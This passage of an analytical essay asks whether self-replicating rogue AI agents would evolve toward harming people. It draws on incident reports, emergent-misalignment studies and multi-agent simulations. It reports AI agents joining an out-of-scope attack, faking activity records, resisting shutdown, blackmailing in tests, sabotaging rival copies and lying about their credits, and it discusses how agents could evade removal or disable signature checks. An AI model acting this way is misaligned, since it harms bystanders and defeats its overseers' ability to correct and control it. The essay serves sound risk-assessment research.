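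These agents had different exercises, amounts of time left and messages in front of them, and chance affects every run. To find out whether the agent that refused had a lasting disposition to refuse, METR would have had to put it in the same position again, which it couldn't do because OpenAI had deactivated the internal model.

The agents' decisions were far from independent. Participation rose from about 20 per cent of the agents on the board to over 90 per cent after the first break-in succeeded. One agent recognised that the attack was out of scope but carried on, reasoning "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." A per-run rate measured on agents working alone could therefore badly underestimate what the same agents do together, even if their weights stay the same.

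These agents were not an evolving population, because OpenAI started every one of them and joining the attack didn't lead an agent to have offspring. Early on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment, including all eleven that METR identified as the attack's main coordinators. METR thinks an outside process probably killed them. They left no descendants, but they did leave notes and techniques that other agents could use.

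### What passes from parent to copy

*Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds* (Rana and Singh, 2026) is a short opinion letter without data. It lists prompts, memories, tools, code and adapters (small files of changes to a model's weights) among the things that AI agents could pass on to their copies. There seem to be no measurements of how faithfully a replicating agent would copy each of these, so that has to be inferred from how they work.

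**Weights.** A computer can copy a file of weights exactly and check the result against the original, so copies inherit weights almost perfectly and simple copying introduces little variation. A stray error will usually either make no difference or break the model. An agent might compress its weights to fit a smaller machine, which alters them slightly, but all copies compressed in the same way would change alike. Lasting differences in weights come mainly from further training or from lineages that began with different models.

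**System prompts** are the standing instructions that a model reads at the start of each run. Software can copy them word for word, but an agent might write new ones for its offspring. Small changes can greatly affect behaviour. Palisade nearly eliminated Grok 4's resistance to shutdown by rewording one instruction. Two copies with identical weights can therefore belong to different variants if their prompts differ. Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, bred agents that differed only in their prompts, and their behaviour still evolved. Rewriting can also weaken inheritance, for example if a safety-trained model softens an instruction to threaten people each time it passes it on.

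**Stored memory.** An agent can keep notes in files and give them to its copies, so the copies can inherit what it learned, including that a threat once worked. Files can be copied exactly, but agents often summarise their notes because a model can read only a limited amount of text at once. During the July incident, the agent that founded the message board sent a compressed file of its findings to a newcomer with the same exercise and a much larger budget. The newcomer skipped checks that its predecessor had already made, and later directed the work of hundreds of others. Agents can also lose their memory easily. Some of their computers reset themselves to an earlier state, and one agent then found messages it had written but could not remember sending.

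**Surrounding software** copies as exactly as weights do, and it changes when a person or an agent edits the code. It determines which tools the model can use, how long the model keeps trying, and whether it must ask for approval before acting. A variant can therefore do more harm because its software allows more, even if the model is no more willing to do harm.

**Fine-tuning**, or further training, changes an agent's weights, and later copies inherit the change exactly. People can do this before they release an agent. An agent that fine-tuned itself would need training examples, spare computing power and a way to check that the result still worked, so self-fine-tuning is probably a slower source of variation than editing a prompt.

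Fine-tuning can also transmit a disposition that nobody can see in the training data. *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* reports an experiment in which researchers made GPT-4.1 misaligned by training it to write insecure code, then had it generate sequences of numbers. They removed numbers with sinister associations, such as 666, and trained another model on the rest. The second model could still become misaligned. An agent that trained a successor on its own output might pass on its willingness to harm in the same way, and a person inspecting the data would find nothing wrong.

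### Borrowing and replacement

AI agents can also acquire traits from agents that are not their ancestors. On the July message board, one agent looked at another's personal mailbox and set up its own the same way. A technique for faking entries in the agents' own activity records spread to about 7 per cent of the transcripts. Agents could also share prompts, notes, software and adapters.

Agents can spread a harmful technique much faster by borrowing it from each other than by reproducing, because existing agents can adopt it without waiting for a new generation. But borrowing also reduces the differences that selection acts on. If compliant agents pick up a threat that works, they gain the same protection as the variant that invented it, and that variant loses its advantage. In that case, harm has become common through imitation rather than selection. Whether an agent uses a borrowed technique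 still depends on its weights and instructions, so some differences between lineages could survive.

Replacement by a newer model is more disruptive. A replicator would have good reason to switch to a more capable open-weight model when one appeared. It could keep its notes, instructions and software, but it would lose any disposition that existed only in the old weights. In Palisade's tests, Claude and GPT models replaced themselves with Qwen at the first copy. If lineages switch models every few months, selection can act on the weights only for that long before the share of harm-willing agents resets to whatever the new model's training produced.

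Some traits can survive even this if an old model's output helps to train its successor. The Deep Feed's *OpenAI traces goblin quirk in GPT-5 models to personality training feedback loop* (2026) describes a harmless case. OpenAI had rewarded its models for a "Nerdy" personality, and the scoring accidentally favoured metaphors about goblins and other creatures. The habit spread into other training data and persisted from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.5. This happened inside one company's training process, so it is only a loose parallel to self-replicating agents.

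### Traits that change together

The goblins are also an example of correlated traits, where selection on one trait also changes the other. If willingness to harm is correlated with a trait that helps agents replicate, it could spread without being useful itself. Pilgrim and colleagues found that the length and accuracy of their agents' answers were correlated in this way, and suggest that emergent misalignment may reflect another such correlation.

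Emergent misalignment is the tendency of a model to become broadly misaligned after training on a narrow set of bad examples. Betley and colleagues first demonstrated it in models trained to write insecure code, which also gave harmful answers to unrelated questions. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reviews later work that produced the same effect by training Qwen, Llama and Gemma models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and recommendations of extreme sports. Training a single, very small adapter was enough to cause it.

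*Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that training Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial advice raised its rate of misaligned answers from 0 to 40.7 per cent. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment* that the effect of such narrow training varied from question to question, and that the model's internal activity before the training partly predicted the pattern. Which traits change together therefore seems to depend partly on the model, and a correlation found in one model family may be weaker or absent in another.

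A criminal who trained an agent only to commit fraud might therefore also change how it treated people who tried to shut it down. The change could also be for the better. Anthropic's training on conversations about ethical dilemmas reduced blackmail in situations that the conversations did not cover. But the emergent-misalignment results mostly concern answers to questions, and an agent that gives malicious answers is not necessarily good at coercion. It might be erratic and easy to detect. The experiments also changed models by training them. Selection among existing copies would produce the same shift only if the copies already differed in their willingness to commit fraud, and the more willing ones also tended to be more hostile to people who tried to shut them down.

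Persistence is the most worrying candidate for a correlated trait, because agents that give up easily will leave fewer copies. According to CyberScoop, OpenAI said the internal model behind most of the Hugging Face attack was "trained to be highly persistent and diligent in its work", and that its training also promoted collaboration between agents. One of the alignment lessons in OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* is that persistence "can amplify misalignment". If that holds generally, selection for persistence could make agents more willing to harm people even where the harm itself didn't help them replicate.

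One incident can't establish this. METR's investigation did not cover how training produced the behaviour, and some Sol agents also joined the attack. A proper test would train copies of one model to different levels of persistence, give them the same obstacles, and compare how often each copy harmed someone to get past them.

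## Establishing whether people or the environment do the selecting

The examples so far assume that nobody controls which agents make copies, but people do control this for commercial AI systems. Developers choose which models to release and retrain models that embarrass them, and customers choose which models to pay for. As long as people make these choices, they can favour obedient agents, and selection may then make willingness to harm rarer.

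*Evolvable AI*, an April 2026 paper by two evolutionary biologists and an AI researcher (Müller, Steels and Szathmáry), names the two possibilities. In a breeder scenario, people decide which AI systems to copy and by what criteria. In an ecosystem scenario, AI systems copy themselves and the environment alone determines which ones persist. Other writers call the first domestication and the second going feral.

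Rogue replicators are in an ecosystem scenario by definition. Most of the published dispute is about whether the AI industry is already in one, or close to it, so an argument that the industry isn't in one may not apply to a population that has already escaped.

### Competition between companies

Hendrycks (2023) claims in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* that harmful selection is already under way. He argues that AI development meets Lewontin's three conditions even if no AI ever copies itself. Companies and armies will run different agents for different purposes, which provides variation. Developers base each model on earlier ones, which provides heredity, since each version only has to resemble the last. Buyers will then adopt some agents more than others.

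Hendrycks argues that selection leads to harm because agents whose owners put fewer limits on them tend to outcompete the rest. If one company tells its agent never to break the law, and a less scrupulous one tells its agent not to get caught, the second agent can do everything the first can and can also commit crimes that would benefit its company and go undetected. It will tend to outperform the first, so rivals will imitate it, and companies that don't will lose business. Hendrycks concludes that the most influential agents will be selfish, by which he means that they spread at the expense of others, whatever they intend.

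This definition is very broad. Hendrycks says that an AI that takes over a task and leaves someone jobless is often behaving selfishly. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which he co-wrote, adds AIs that help people build more intelligent successors that are harder to understand. His conclusion could hold in an industry full of such systems even if none of them threatened anyone, so it gives only limited support to a claim about coercion.

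The reasoning about limits is more useful here because it doesn't depend on companies. A rogue agent that is willing to threaten people has all the options of a compliant agent and one more. But an extra option helps only an agent that uses it well. Hendrycks has in mind agents that do harm only when they expect to benefit or to go undetected. An agent that threatens everyone, or misjudges who will find out, could easily do worse than one that never makes threats.

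### What breeders can achieve

The philosophers Boudry and Friederich accept in *The Selfish Machine?* that AI development may meet Lewontin's conditions. They object that Hendrycks uses this minimal definition to show that selection is happening, then draws a conclusion that holds only for blind selection, where nobody chooses. Dog breeding meets the same three conditions: dogs differ in temperament, puppies take after their parents, and people have killed aggressive dogs or kept them from breeding. This has made many breeds meek. Boudry later wrote in Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026) that "everything depends on the selection pressures and on who controls reproduction".

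Breeders can also favour aggression, as they have with fighting dogs. Boudry and Friederich warn that "domesticated" does not mean "safe", and that an army could domesticate AI systems by selecting the most lethal ones.

They also argue that populations can be more or less Darwinian. They draw on the philosopher of biology Peter Godfrey-Smith's idea of a Darwinian space, which compares populations on several scales at once. The table applies some of these scales to rogue replicators. The entries in the last column are inferences, since there is no such population to examine.

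| Scale | Typical Darwinian population | Rogue replicators |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses which members reproduce | Nobody | Nobody outside the population |
| Accuracy of copying | High, with some errors | Exact for weights, looser for prompts and notes |
| Size of changes | Mostly small | Small edits, but also replacement of the whole model |
| Source of inherited traits | Parents | Parents and any other agent they can borrow from |
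| Reason for success | Mostly the member's own traits | Its own traits, and luck in where a copy lands and who is watching |

Boudry and Friederich think the most important difference between AI products and wild animals is who or what determines which of them reproduce. In that respect, rogue replicators are much closer to wild animals. The other rows still count against the argument, because borrowing, wholesale replacement and luck all weaken the link between an agent's disposition and the number of descendants that share it. Selection could still work, but it would be slower and less reliable than in the opening example.

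The competition between companies that Hendrycks describes could also push towards safety. Boudry and Friederich point out that flying became much safer while airlines competed for passengers. The Lockerbie bombing of 1988 exposed security failures at Pan Am, and the resulting legal settlements contributed to the airline's bankruptcy. Regulators, courts and customers all punished carelessness. Boudry and Friederich concede that AI, unlike aviation, is hard even for its makers to understand, and that it has far more uses and therefore more ways to fail.

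Another difference is that a passenger who chooses a careless airline may die in a crash, whereas a company's agent that blackmails someone usually harms a stranger. Customers have less reason to punish that harm, so preventing it depends more on the law. That legal protection would largely disappear with rogue replicators, because they have no owner to sue.

### Whether breeders can keep control

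Müller and colleagues think the comparison with farm animals is too reassuring. People bred cows for milk and maize for size, and neither trait made the breeder's job harder. But people will breed AI for intelligence, which could help it deceive its breeders and escape. Boudry, in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, answers that chess programs have far surpassed the best human players without becoming any harder to control.

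Chess programs are a weak comparison because they can only choose moves. The agents that attacked Hugging Face had general skills, and OpenAI had trained the main model among them to be persistent. But more capable models aren't always harder to control. Claude models became more capable after 2025, yet they stopped resorting to blackmail in the original test.

Another problem is that open-weight models may have no single breeder. A platform might favour agents that hold people's attention, while a criminal might favour agents that get past a filter. Boudry replies that this resembles most of the history of farming, in which thousands of breeders with different tastes, and often no plan, produced the varieties we know. He argues that if criminals breed agents for fraud, the harm comes from the criminals' intentions, not from blind evolution.

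He is right about the cause, but the cause makes little difference to the make-up of a rogue population. If agents willing to cause harm escaped from a criminal's stock, they would still pass on that willingness.

The two sides also disagree about the Darwin Gödel Machine, a research system that keeps an archive of coding agents, picks one, has a language model rewrite it and tests the new version. Müller and colleagues think it brings AI closer to an ecosystem scenario. Boudry points out that people chose the coding tests that largely determine which agents have offspring. On the evidence he gives, this is still breeding, although people have automated much of the work.

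Boudry published a short version of his criticisms in July 2026, in the same journal as *Evolvable AI*. In *Reply to Boudry*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) respond that breeders will have to judge complicated AI systems by their behaviour alone, and that this "phenotypic" evaluation could miss rare but catastrophic failures. In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry agrees that this is a risk, but says that breeders worked this way for millennia, knowing nothing about genes. He and Friederich had already illustrated the risk with potato breeders, who sometimes produced poisonous plants by reactivating a dormant gene.

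Suppose a developer tests 1,000 variants. Ten threaten people openly, ten do so only when they detect no sign of testing, and 980 never do. The developer catches and removes the first ten but misses the second ten. The share willing to do harm falls from 2 per cent to about 1 per cent, and repeating the test doesn't reduce it further. Imperfect testing leaves some harmful variants in place, but it doesn't make them more common. The hidden ones would need another advantage to spread, such as getting better results for customers. The trade-off between usefulness and controllability that Müller and colleagues describe would provide one, if it exists.

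Mistakes are also harder to correct with AI than with potatoes. A farmer can stop planting a poisonous variety, but nobody can recall model weights that thousands of people have downloaded.

Müller and colleagues cite the two main replication studies, by Pan and colleagues and by Air and colleagues, to show that the danger is near. They describe the studies as evidence of self-replication "without explicit prompting" and of "unauthorized self-copying". Both descriptions overstate the results, because the researchers had told their agents to keep running or to copy themselves. The studies are good evidence that agents can replicate, but not that they will leave their breeders' control without being told to.

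### Deception with and without replication

Müller and colleagues also think that AI systems could use deception to gain leverage over people and eventually to start replicating. Boudry argues that today's language models only appear to deceive, because they imitate the people whose writing they learned from. He thinks real deception requires the deceiver to have something to gain. A moth whose wing pattern fools predators leaves more offspring, so the pattern spreads, but a language model doesn't leave more copies when it fools somebody.

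To support this, he quotes the engineer Eric Drexler, best known for his early work on nanotechnology. Drexler says that selection in machine learning acts on parameters, architectures and training procedures, "not whole systems facing survival pressures".

Among rogue replicators, however, whole systems would face survival pressures. A copy that deceives its hosting company keeps running and can make more copies, while the company deletes any copy that fails. Boudry finds this feedback missing from today's models. It would favour successful deception even if the first agent to try it was only imitating a story.

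Drexler's other point, which Boudry also quotes, is that AI products increasingly combine dozens of models, each started for a short task, with no lasting entity behind them. This point applies better to rogue replicators. If a rogue agent were built this way, its offspring might inherit only some of its parts. A disposition that depended on the whole combination could then be lost before selection had much effect.

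### After people lose control of copying

Both sides agree that a population beyond human control would be dangerous, although they disagree about today's AI. Boudry and Friederich accept Hendrycks's conclusion if AI systems compete and reproduce for many generations without supervision. Boudry finds it plausible that this is bound to happen eventually, through accident or deliberate release. He expects such agents would be very hard to eradicate completely, and he supports a ban on releasing them. The critics' main objection is therefore about whether the ecosystem scenario will arise soon, and it no longer applies once we assume the scenario has arisen.

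Boudry still doubts that the result would be catastrophic. He expects defenders and feral AIs to keep adapting to each other, as defenders and computer viruses have done for decades, and notes that parasites rarely wipe out their hosts. But computer viruses are a poor precedent for an evolving population because most of them copy without mutating, as Boudry and Friederich themselves say. Human programmers wrote the improved versions, so that arms race was mostly between people.

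People would still influence a rogue population by deleting agents, but they could delete only the ones they found. *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, a summary from Szathmáry's institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, compares such deletion to treating bacteria with antibiotics. Imperfect control selects most strongly for traits that help the target escape it.

This is a good argument that rogue agents would become better at evading removal, but not that they would become more willing to harm people, because an agent can also survive by hiding, moving often or making more copies. Agents willing to harm people would come to dominate only if coercion worked better than these alternatives, or improved survival enough when combined with them.

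The domestication argument also partly applies here. Dogs became gentler partly because people killed the ones that attacked them. Defenders could have a similar effect through targeted eradication, removing harmful variants at a higher rate than others, even without any control over copying, as in the second version of the opening example.

### Descent from domesticated models

A reader commenting on Boudry's essay pointed out that AI could become feral but never wild. Unlike wolves, which have always bred without people, feral dogs descend from animals that people bred, and they still wag their tails and are more likely to lick people than bite them. Rogue agents would likewise start with whatever restraint their developers had trained into them.

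That restraint might last a long time, because copying alone wouldn't weaken it. It would disappear only if somebody changed the weights or instructions, or if less restrained variants were already present and left more copies.

But the first rogue agents probably wouldn't be typical of domesticated ones. Criminals might have chosen them for aggression, and an agent that escaped without help would have had to disobey the people in charge of it, or at least exceed what they authorised. Low rates of misbehaviour in ordinary commercial models could therefore lead people to underestimate how often the first rogue agents would misbehave.

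An owner could also lose control gradually. Boudry and Friederich mention house cats, whose domestication is incomplete because most of them choose their own mates. A criminal might let agents copy themselves, collect the money they make and ignore how they make it. The criminal could still switch the agents off, but would be favouring the ones that earned the most, including any that did so by threatening people. Charles Darwin used the term "unconscious selection" for this kind of breeding, in which people change a population without meaning to.

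### The number of generations

Boudry and Friederich say that blind selection would take "many generations" to produce the traits Hendrycks fears. Boudry later wrote of thousands of generations, and more recently of "millions of rounds", but gave no calculation for either figure. Replication took up to an hour in Palisade's tests. At one hour per generation, 5,000 generations would take about seven months, and a million would take more than a century.

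Hendrycks suggests that AI systems could eventually modify themselves thousands of times an hour. An agent might edit its instructions that often, but it couldn't send 100 gigabytes of weights to a new computer at that rate over today's connections.

Boudry estimates how long it would take to create a stable drive for self-preservation in systems that have none, which is a harder task than the one in this argument. In laboratory tests, some agents already coerce people or sabotage efforts to stop them, so selection would only have to make an existing tendency more common. That took ten rounds in the opening example, where the ratio of harm-willing to compliant agents grew by 60 per cent per round. If the ratio grew by only 1 per cent per round, it would take about 460.

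460 rounds is far fewer than thousands or millions, but each round includes an attempt to remove the agents. If defenders made one attempt a week, the rounds would take almost nine years, however quickly the agents copied themselves in between.

Boudry also compares escaped AI with the virus that causes Covid-19. The virus came from a lineage that had evolved in the wild for hundreds of millions of years before it reached people, while AI systems have always depended on people. The first rogue agents might therefore be bad at surviving alone, and many lineages could die out before selection changed them much. But agents can work out how to hide, and search for information about hiding, without waiting for a useful mutation.

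### Agents that direct their own evolution

The agents might take over the breeder's role. Boudry and Friederich think that sufficiently intelligent AI systems would plan their own development, which would make it no more "blind" than breeding by humans. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (2026) distinguishes agent-directed evolution, in which agents decide where to search for improvements, from Darwinian evolution, which selects among existing variants, and Lamarckian evolution, in which learned improvements are inherited. Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* describes how a language model might direct its own evolution by predicting what it will need to survive and replicate, then finding suitable code and adding it to itself.

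The Effective Altruism Forum post *Evolution is dumb and slow, right?* argues that an AI that can write any code is still subject to selection, because some of that code will persist and spread more than the rest.

For rogue replicators, the objection seems right. Agents that plan ahead can change which variants appear, but the environment still affects which of them last. To prevent this, a single agent or a closely coordinated group would have to control all the copying and suppress any lineage it didn't want. That would be difficult for copies scattered across other people's computers. A compliant agent could keep its own lineage compliant by checking that its offspring had the same instructions, but it couldn't prevent a harm-willing lineage from growing faster.

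The argument also doesn't require agents to be selfish. Pilgrim and colleagues cite a 2026 paper by Ramsey and Tao titled *Selfishness is not the reason evolutionary AI is dangerous*. Suppose a rogue replicator threatens a technician to protect other copies, and defenders delete it as a result. If enough of the copies it saved share its disposition, the disposition can spread even though the agent sacrificed itself. Replicators could also do damage without being harm-willing. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research warns that they could divert resources that people need to survive.

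### Telling which scenario a system is in

Rana and Singh propose that developers add an "evolvability risk assessment" to their existing safety checks. Assessors would look for five properties in the whole system, including the model, memory, tools and instructions. The table applies them to three real cases and to the population that the argument assumes.

| Property | Darwin Gödel Machine | July 2026 swarm | Qwen's run across four countries | Assumed rogue population |
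|---|---|---|---|---|
| Makes new copies or instances by itself | Yes, within the experiment | No, OpenAI started every agent | Yes | Yes |
| Passes on lasting traits | Yes | Only notes and techniques | Yes | Yes |
| Produces variation | Yes, a model rewrites the agents | Yes, in notes and techniques | None reported | Yes |
| Faces selection | Yes, through coding tests | Only among techniques | None reported | Yes, through removal |
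| Has access to outside systems | No, it runs in isolation | Yes | Only to prepared servers | Yes |

The Darwin Gödel Machine has four of the five properties, more than the Qwen run, but it is clearly a breeder scenario. The assessment measures whether a system can evolve, and it counts benchmarks and market success as selection pressures along with survival and evasion. To find out whether people or the environment do the selecting, assessors would also need to establish whether people can stop any given copy from making more. People could do this in all three real cases, although OpenAI took days to notice what its agents were doing.

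Rana and Singh propose limits on releases that come closer to measuring this. Agents could not acquire cloud computing by themselves or deploy themselves without supervision. Developers would have to test whether they could still shut an agent down in unfamiliar conditions. Each approved variant would carry a digital signature that its developer could revoke. But a signature works only if the computer running the agent checks it, and an agent that has taken over a computer could switch off the check.

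Developers would also keep lineage records showing which prompts, memories and adapters each version had inherited. These records would help settle whether copies differ in lasting ways, which METR couldn't determine after the July attack. They would cover only agents whose operators kept records, so they would miss a rogue population, which would have no operator.

Müller and colleagues want centralised, "absolute and complete" human control over AI reproduction, according to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research. Developers could still do this for models that run only on their own servers. It is too late for open-weight models that people have already downloaded, which are the most likely source of the first rogue replicators.

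## Estimating what a replicating agent gains by harm

In the opening example, 80 per cent of the harm-willing agents survived each removal attempt, against 50 per cent of the compliant ones. Those figures were invented on the assumption that a compliant agent does nothing to protect itself. A real one could copy itself to another computer at the first sign of a removal attempt. If that raised its survival rate to 70 per cent, the harm-willing agents' advantage would fall from 60 per cent per round (80 ÷ 50) to 14 per cent (80 ÷ 70), and they would need about 35 rounds instead of ten to become a majority.

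The advantage of harm is therefore the difference between what an agent gets by harming someone and what it could get by the best harmless method available. Over one round, a variant grows by its survival rate multiplied by one plus the number of copies that each survivor makes. If *s* is the survival rate and *c* the number of copies, then

advantage = [*s*(harm) × (1 + *c*(harm))] ÷ [*s*(harmless) × (1 + *c*(harmless))] − 1

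If both methods are equally safe, but harm lets an agent make two new copies per round and the harmless method only one, the advantage of harm is 50 per cent (3 ÷ 2 − 1, counting the original). All the figures below leave out what an agent loses when it gets caught, which has to be subtracted afterwards.

### Computers and money

A hijacked computer is worth at most the rent it saves the agent. At the prices Air and colleagues give, renting the processors for their largest model costs $120 to $192 a day, and renting the one for a smaller model costs $24 to $48. If the owner took ten days to notice the intruder, which is the median detection time they give, the agent would have saved between $240 and $1,920. An agent that can earn $200 a day and open an account with a hosting company could rent the same computer without having to search for a vulnerable machine with powerful enough processors.

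But a rogue agent may have no lawful income. Most paid work requires an identity, a bank account and customers who don't ask many questions. If an agent can't earn anything, its harmless method produces no copies, and hijacking one computer per round gives it an advantage of 100 per cent. If it can earn one computer's rent in the time it would take to hijack one, the advantage is zero. For most agents, the advantage would probably be somewhere in between, depending on how good they were at earning money and at hijacking computers.

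Agents can break into computers. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes Claude models gaining unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations, but these incidents are not evidence on whether intrusion helps an agent last longer.

Hijacking computers might also do little to change the share of harm-willing agents. An agent that would never threaten or injure anyone might still run on a stranger's server without permission. If nearly all rogue replicators do this, harm-willing agents would have an advantage only if they hijacked more computers than the rest, perhaps because agents willing to harm people also tend to be more willing to hijack.

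Theft and fraud bring in money, which an agent can spend on computers, so the same comparison applies. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment in which dishonesty clearly pays. Between three and eight agents with identical costs sold goods, each trying to maximise its own profit. In the textbook version of this game, sellers undercut one another until nobody makes a profit. When the agents had a private channel, they began colluding almost immediately and had agreed on minimum prices by the third round. When the researchers removed the channel, the agents matched prices through the public listings.

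A cartel like this earns more than honest competitors would, but only if every seller joins, because an honest seller that undercut the cartel would take its customers. Price-fixing would therefore raise the group's profits without helping its members outgrow an honest rival in the same market. Fraud against people outside the population doesn't depend on every agent taking part, so it could give the agents that commit it an advantage over those that don't.

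### Sabotage between copies of one model

Rogue agents might also compete with each other for computers. In the same work, Anthropic tested what happens when agents get in each other's way. The researchers started three copies of one Claude model on a shared machine and told each to rewrite the same program in a different programming language. None of the copies had any information about the others. The researchers ran this test 120 times for each model and watched each run for four hours.

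All the models quickly assumed that the other agents were obstructing them on purpose and began to sabotage them. They disabled each other's accounts, ran programs that repeatedly killed competing work, and disguised their own code as another agent's. In many runs, one agent won by locking the other two out of the machine. In others, all but one gave up, or all three agreed to stop.

The outcome depended heavily on the model. Most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or without a settlement. With Mythos 5, 98 per cent of runs ended in a truce, and the agents often apologised, removed their malicious code and asked a human to decide.

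Sole control of a computer would be valuable to a replicator, but the runs that ended by force don't show that sabotage gives an agent an advantage. All three agents had the same weights, and sabotage was common to all the models, so the winner had no greater willingness to harm that a copy would inherit. The winner also didn't copy itself. To measure an advantage, researchers would have to test agents trained to sabotage against agents trained not to, and record which ones still controlled the machine at the end.

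In some runs with the two Mythos models, one agent won by force, locking the others out, but then restored their access and agreed to a truce. In several Mythos 5 runs, the agents settled the matter with a contest to see which language produced the fastest program. In one of these, the agent working in Rust looked for criteria that would seem neutral but favour Rust. The losers conceded, and the Rust agent got control of the program through negotiation.

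In a rogue population, the value of sabotage would depend on what happens to the victim's computer. A saboteur that takes over the computer gains room for one more copy. If the saboteur only deletes the victim, any lineage can move in, and a lineage with 1 per cent of the population could expect to fill about 1 per cent of the vacancies.

Saboteurs' advantage also depends on how scarce free computers are. If there are none, and one saboteur in five takes over a rival's machine in each round, saboteurs would have a 20 per cent advantage over peaceful agents. If free computers are easy to find, an agent can use one without fighting. Two saboteurs that fight each other could also both lose time that peaceful agents would spend copying themselves, in which case the advantage would shrink as saboteurs became more common.

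A saboteur might also lose the benefits of cooperation. Anthropic gave 45 Mythos Preview agents a shared forum and asked them to look for security flaws in 15 software projects. They found 266 flaws while processing 27 million tokens (the chunks of text that a model reads and writes). Agents working separately found 21 while processing 6.5 million tokens. The cooperating group found about three times as many flaws per token, but roughly half of them were outside the core code that the separate agents had been told to focus on. Within the core code, the two groups found about the same number per token.

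The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* reports a clearer benefit in the July attack on Hugging Face, in which agents became more capable by using techniques others had posted on the message board. An agent known to its neighbours as a saboteur might not get such help.

### Competition for food in a grid world

Simulations in which agents can die come closer to measuring survival. In *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, Masumori and Ikegami (2025) placed language-model agents in a grid world based on Sugarscape, a 1990s simulation in which simple agents compete for food. An agent uses 2 units of energy when it moves and 1 when it stays put. It gains 50 units from a food source, needs 150 to produce an offspring, and dies if it runs out. It can also give energy to a neighbour, or kill the neighbour and take its energy.

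In the harshest test, two agents started next to each other with 20 units each and no food anywhere. GPT-4o attacked in 83 per cent of trials, and Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash in 50 per cent. The other five models never attacked, and Claude 3.5 Haiku usually shared its energy. The percentages are all multiples of one sixth, which suggests only six trials per model. When the instructions also called the agent "a player in a simulation game", GPT-4o's rate fell to 17 per cent.

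Under the simulation's rules, an agent that stays put can last about 20 steps. If it kills its neighbour at the start and takes all 20 units of the neighbour's energy, it can last about 40 steps before it starves. Where there is food, a single source provides more than twice as much energy as this victim. An attacker can gain more from a neighbour with 150 units, which carries as much energy as three food sources, enough to produce an offspring.

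Masumori and Ikegami also ran longer simulations of 1,000 steps, in which agents could reproduce only while there were fewer than 60 of them. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash agents sometimes attacked even though food was available. When the population was at its limit, each killing made room for one offspring, but any agent with enough energy could then reproduce, not just the killer.

Masumori and Ikegami report how often agents attacked, but not whether the attackers lived longer or left more offspring. They also describe no inherited differences in aggression, so even a successful attacker would not have passed on a greater tendency to attack. The simulation therefore supports the claim that scarcity can provoke some models to kill, but it doesn't show whether killing is a good strategy.

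Another of their tests shows that an agent can protect itself without hurting anyone. When they told GPT-4o to collect some treasure, it set off in every trial if the path was safe, but in only a third of trials if the path crossed lethal poison. An agent that refuses a dangerous task improves its own chances of survival and harms only whoever wanted the task done.

### Crime and survival in a simulated town

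*Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) describes a much more elaborate simulation. Ten agents lived in a town for 15 days, with more than 120 tools for talking, voting, doing research and other activities. They constantly lost energy, needed credits to recharge, and died if their energy reached zero.

An agent started with three credits and could earn more by presenting its achievements to the others, who voted on which agents deserved a grant. It could also ask for gifts or steal up to ten credits at a time. Theft was illegal, and the victim and anyone nearby would know who had done it. A thief might gain three times its starting wealth in one theft, but lose votes when it next applied for a grant.

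The researchers set up five towns with the same rules and roles. In four of them a single model ran every agent, and the fifth had a mixture of all four models. The towns with the most crime were not consistently the ones where agents survived, although Live Science's *AI agents resorted to crime and self-destruction to survive* presents the crimes as a means of staying alive. The crime counts for the single-model towns come from Euronews (2026) and IFLScience, and the count for the mixed town comes from Akkil and colleagues.

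| Model running the agents | Crimes | Survivors out of ten |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0 | 10 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 683 | 10 |
| Mixture of all four | 237 | 3 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 183 | 0 (all dead within four days) |
| GPT-5-mini | 2 | 0 (all dead within seven days) |

Everyone survived in both the most criminal town and the one with no crime. Skill at staying alive probably explains more of the difference in survival between towns than crime does. According to Euronews, the GPT-5-mini agents failed to take the actions they needed to survive. One Grok agent told the others it was dying and begged for a credit when it already had about 15. It never used its credits to recharge, so stealing more would not have saved it.

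The mixed town is the best test because agents with different dispositions lived under the same conditions. Two Gemini agents, Flora and Mira, committed 216 of the 237 crimes. Only 20 of these were thefts, and the rest were assaults and arson, which brought in no credits. The agents had a reason other than credits to commit assaults, because their instructions listed physical dominance as one way to raise their "influence", while also warning that violence was criminal.

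Akkil and colleagues name two of the three survivors, both Claude agents. One had committed no crimes. The other, Kade, had committed three, all against Flora, after Flora twice burned down Kade's home. So agents could survive in a violent town while committing few or no crimes. This doesn't show that restraint kept them alive, since Claude agents may also have been better at managing their energy.

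IFLScience gives a higher count of 352 crimes for the mixed town and quotes the team's remark that the total levelled off when seven agents died. The deaths are a simpler explanation than growing restraint, which the paper raises as a possibility.

The researchers ran each town several times and report one representative run of each. They have released the logs, so someone could check whether thieves outlived honest agents that used the same model. But the logs can't show whether crime helped agents reproduce, because new agents could join only if 70 per cent of the residents agreed, and none joined any of the towns.

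In the Claude town, Akkil and colleagues checked the agents' statements against the credit records and found 18 cases of an agent asking for a credit while falsely claiming to have none, more than in any other town. All ten agents survived, so lying can't explain any difference in survival among them. The false claims do suggest that a model that avoids open crime may still commit less visible fraud if doing so has little downside.

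### Threats against the people in charge

None of these simulations tested coercion of people, the kind of harm the argument mostly depends on. The blackmail tests counted how often a model sent a threat, without measuring how often a threat would work. They also gave the model the access, the target and the secret.

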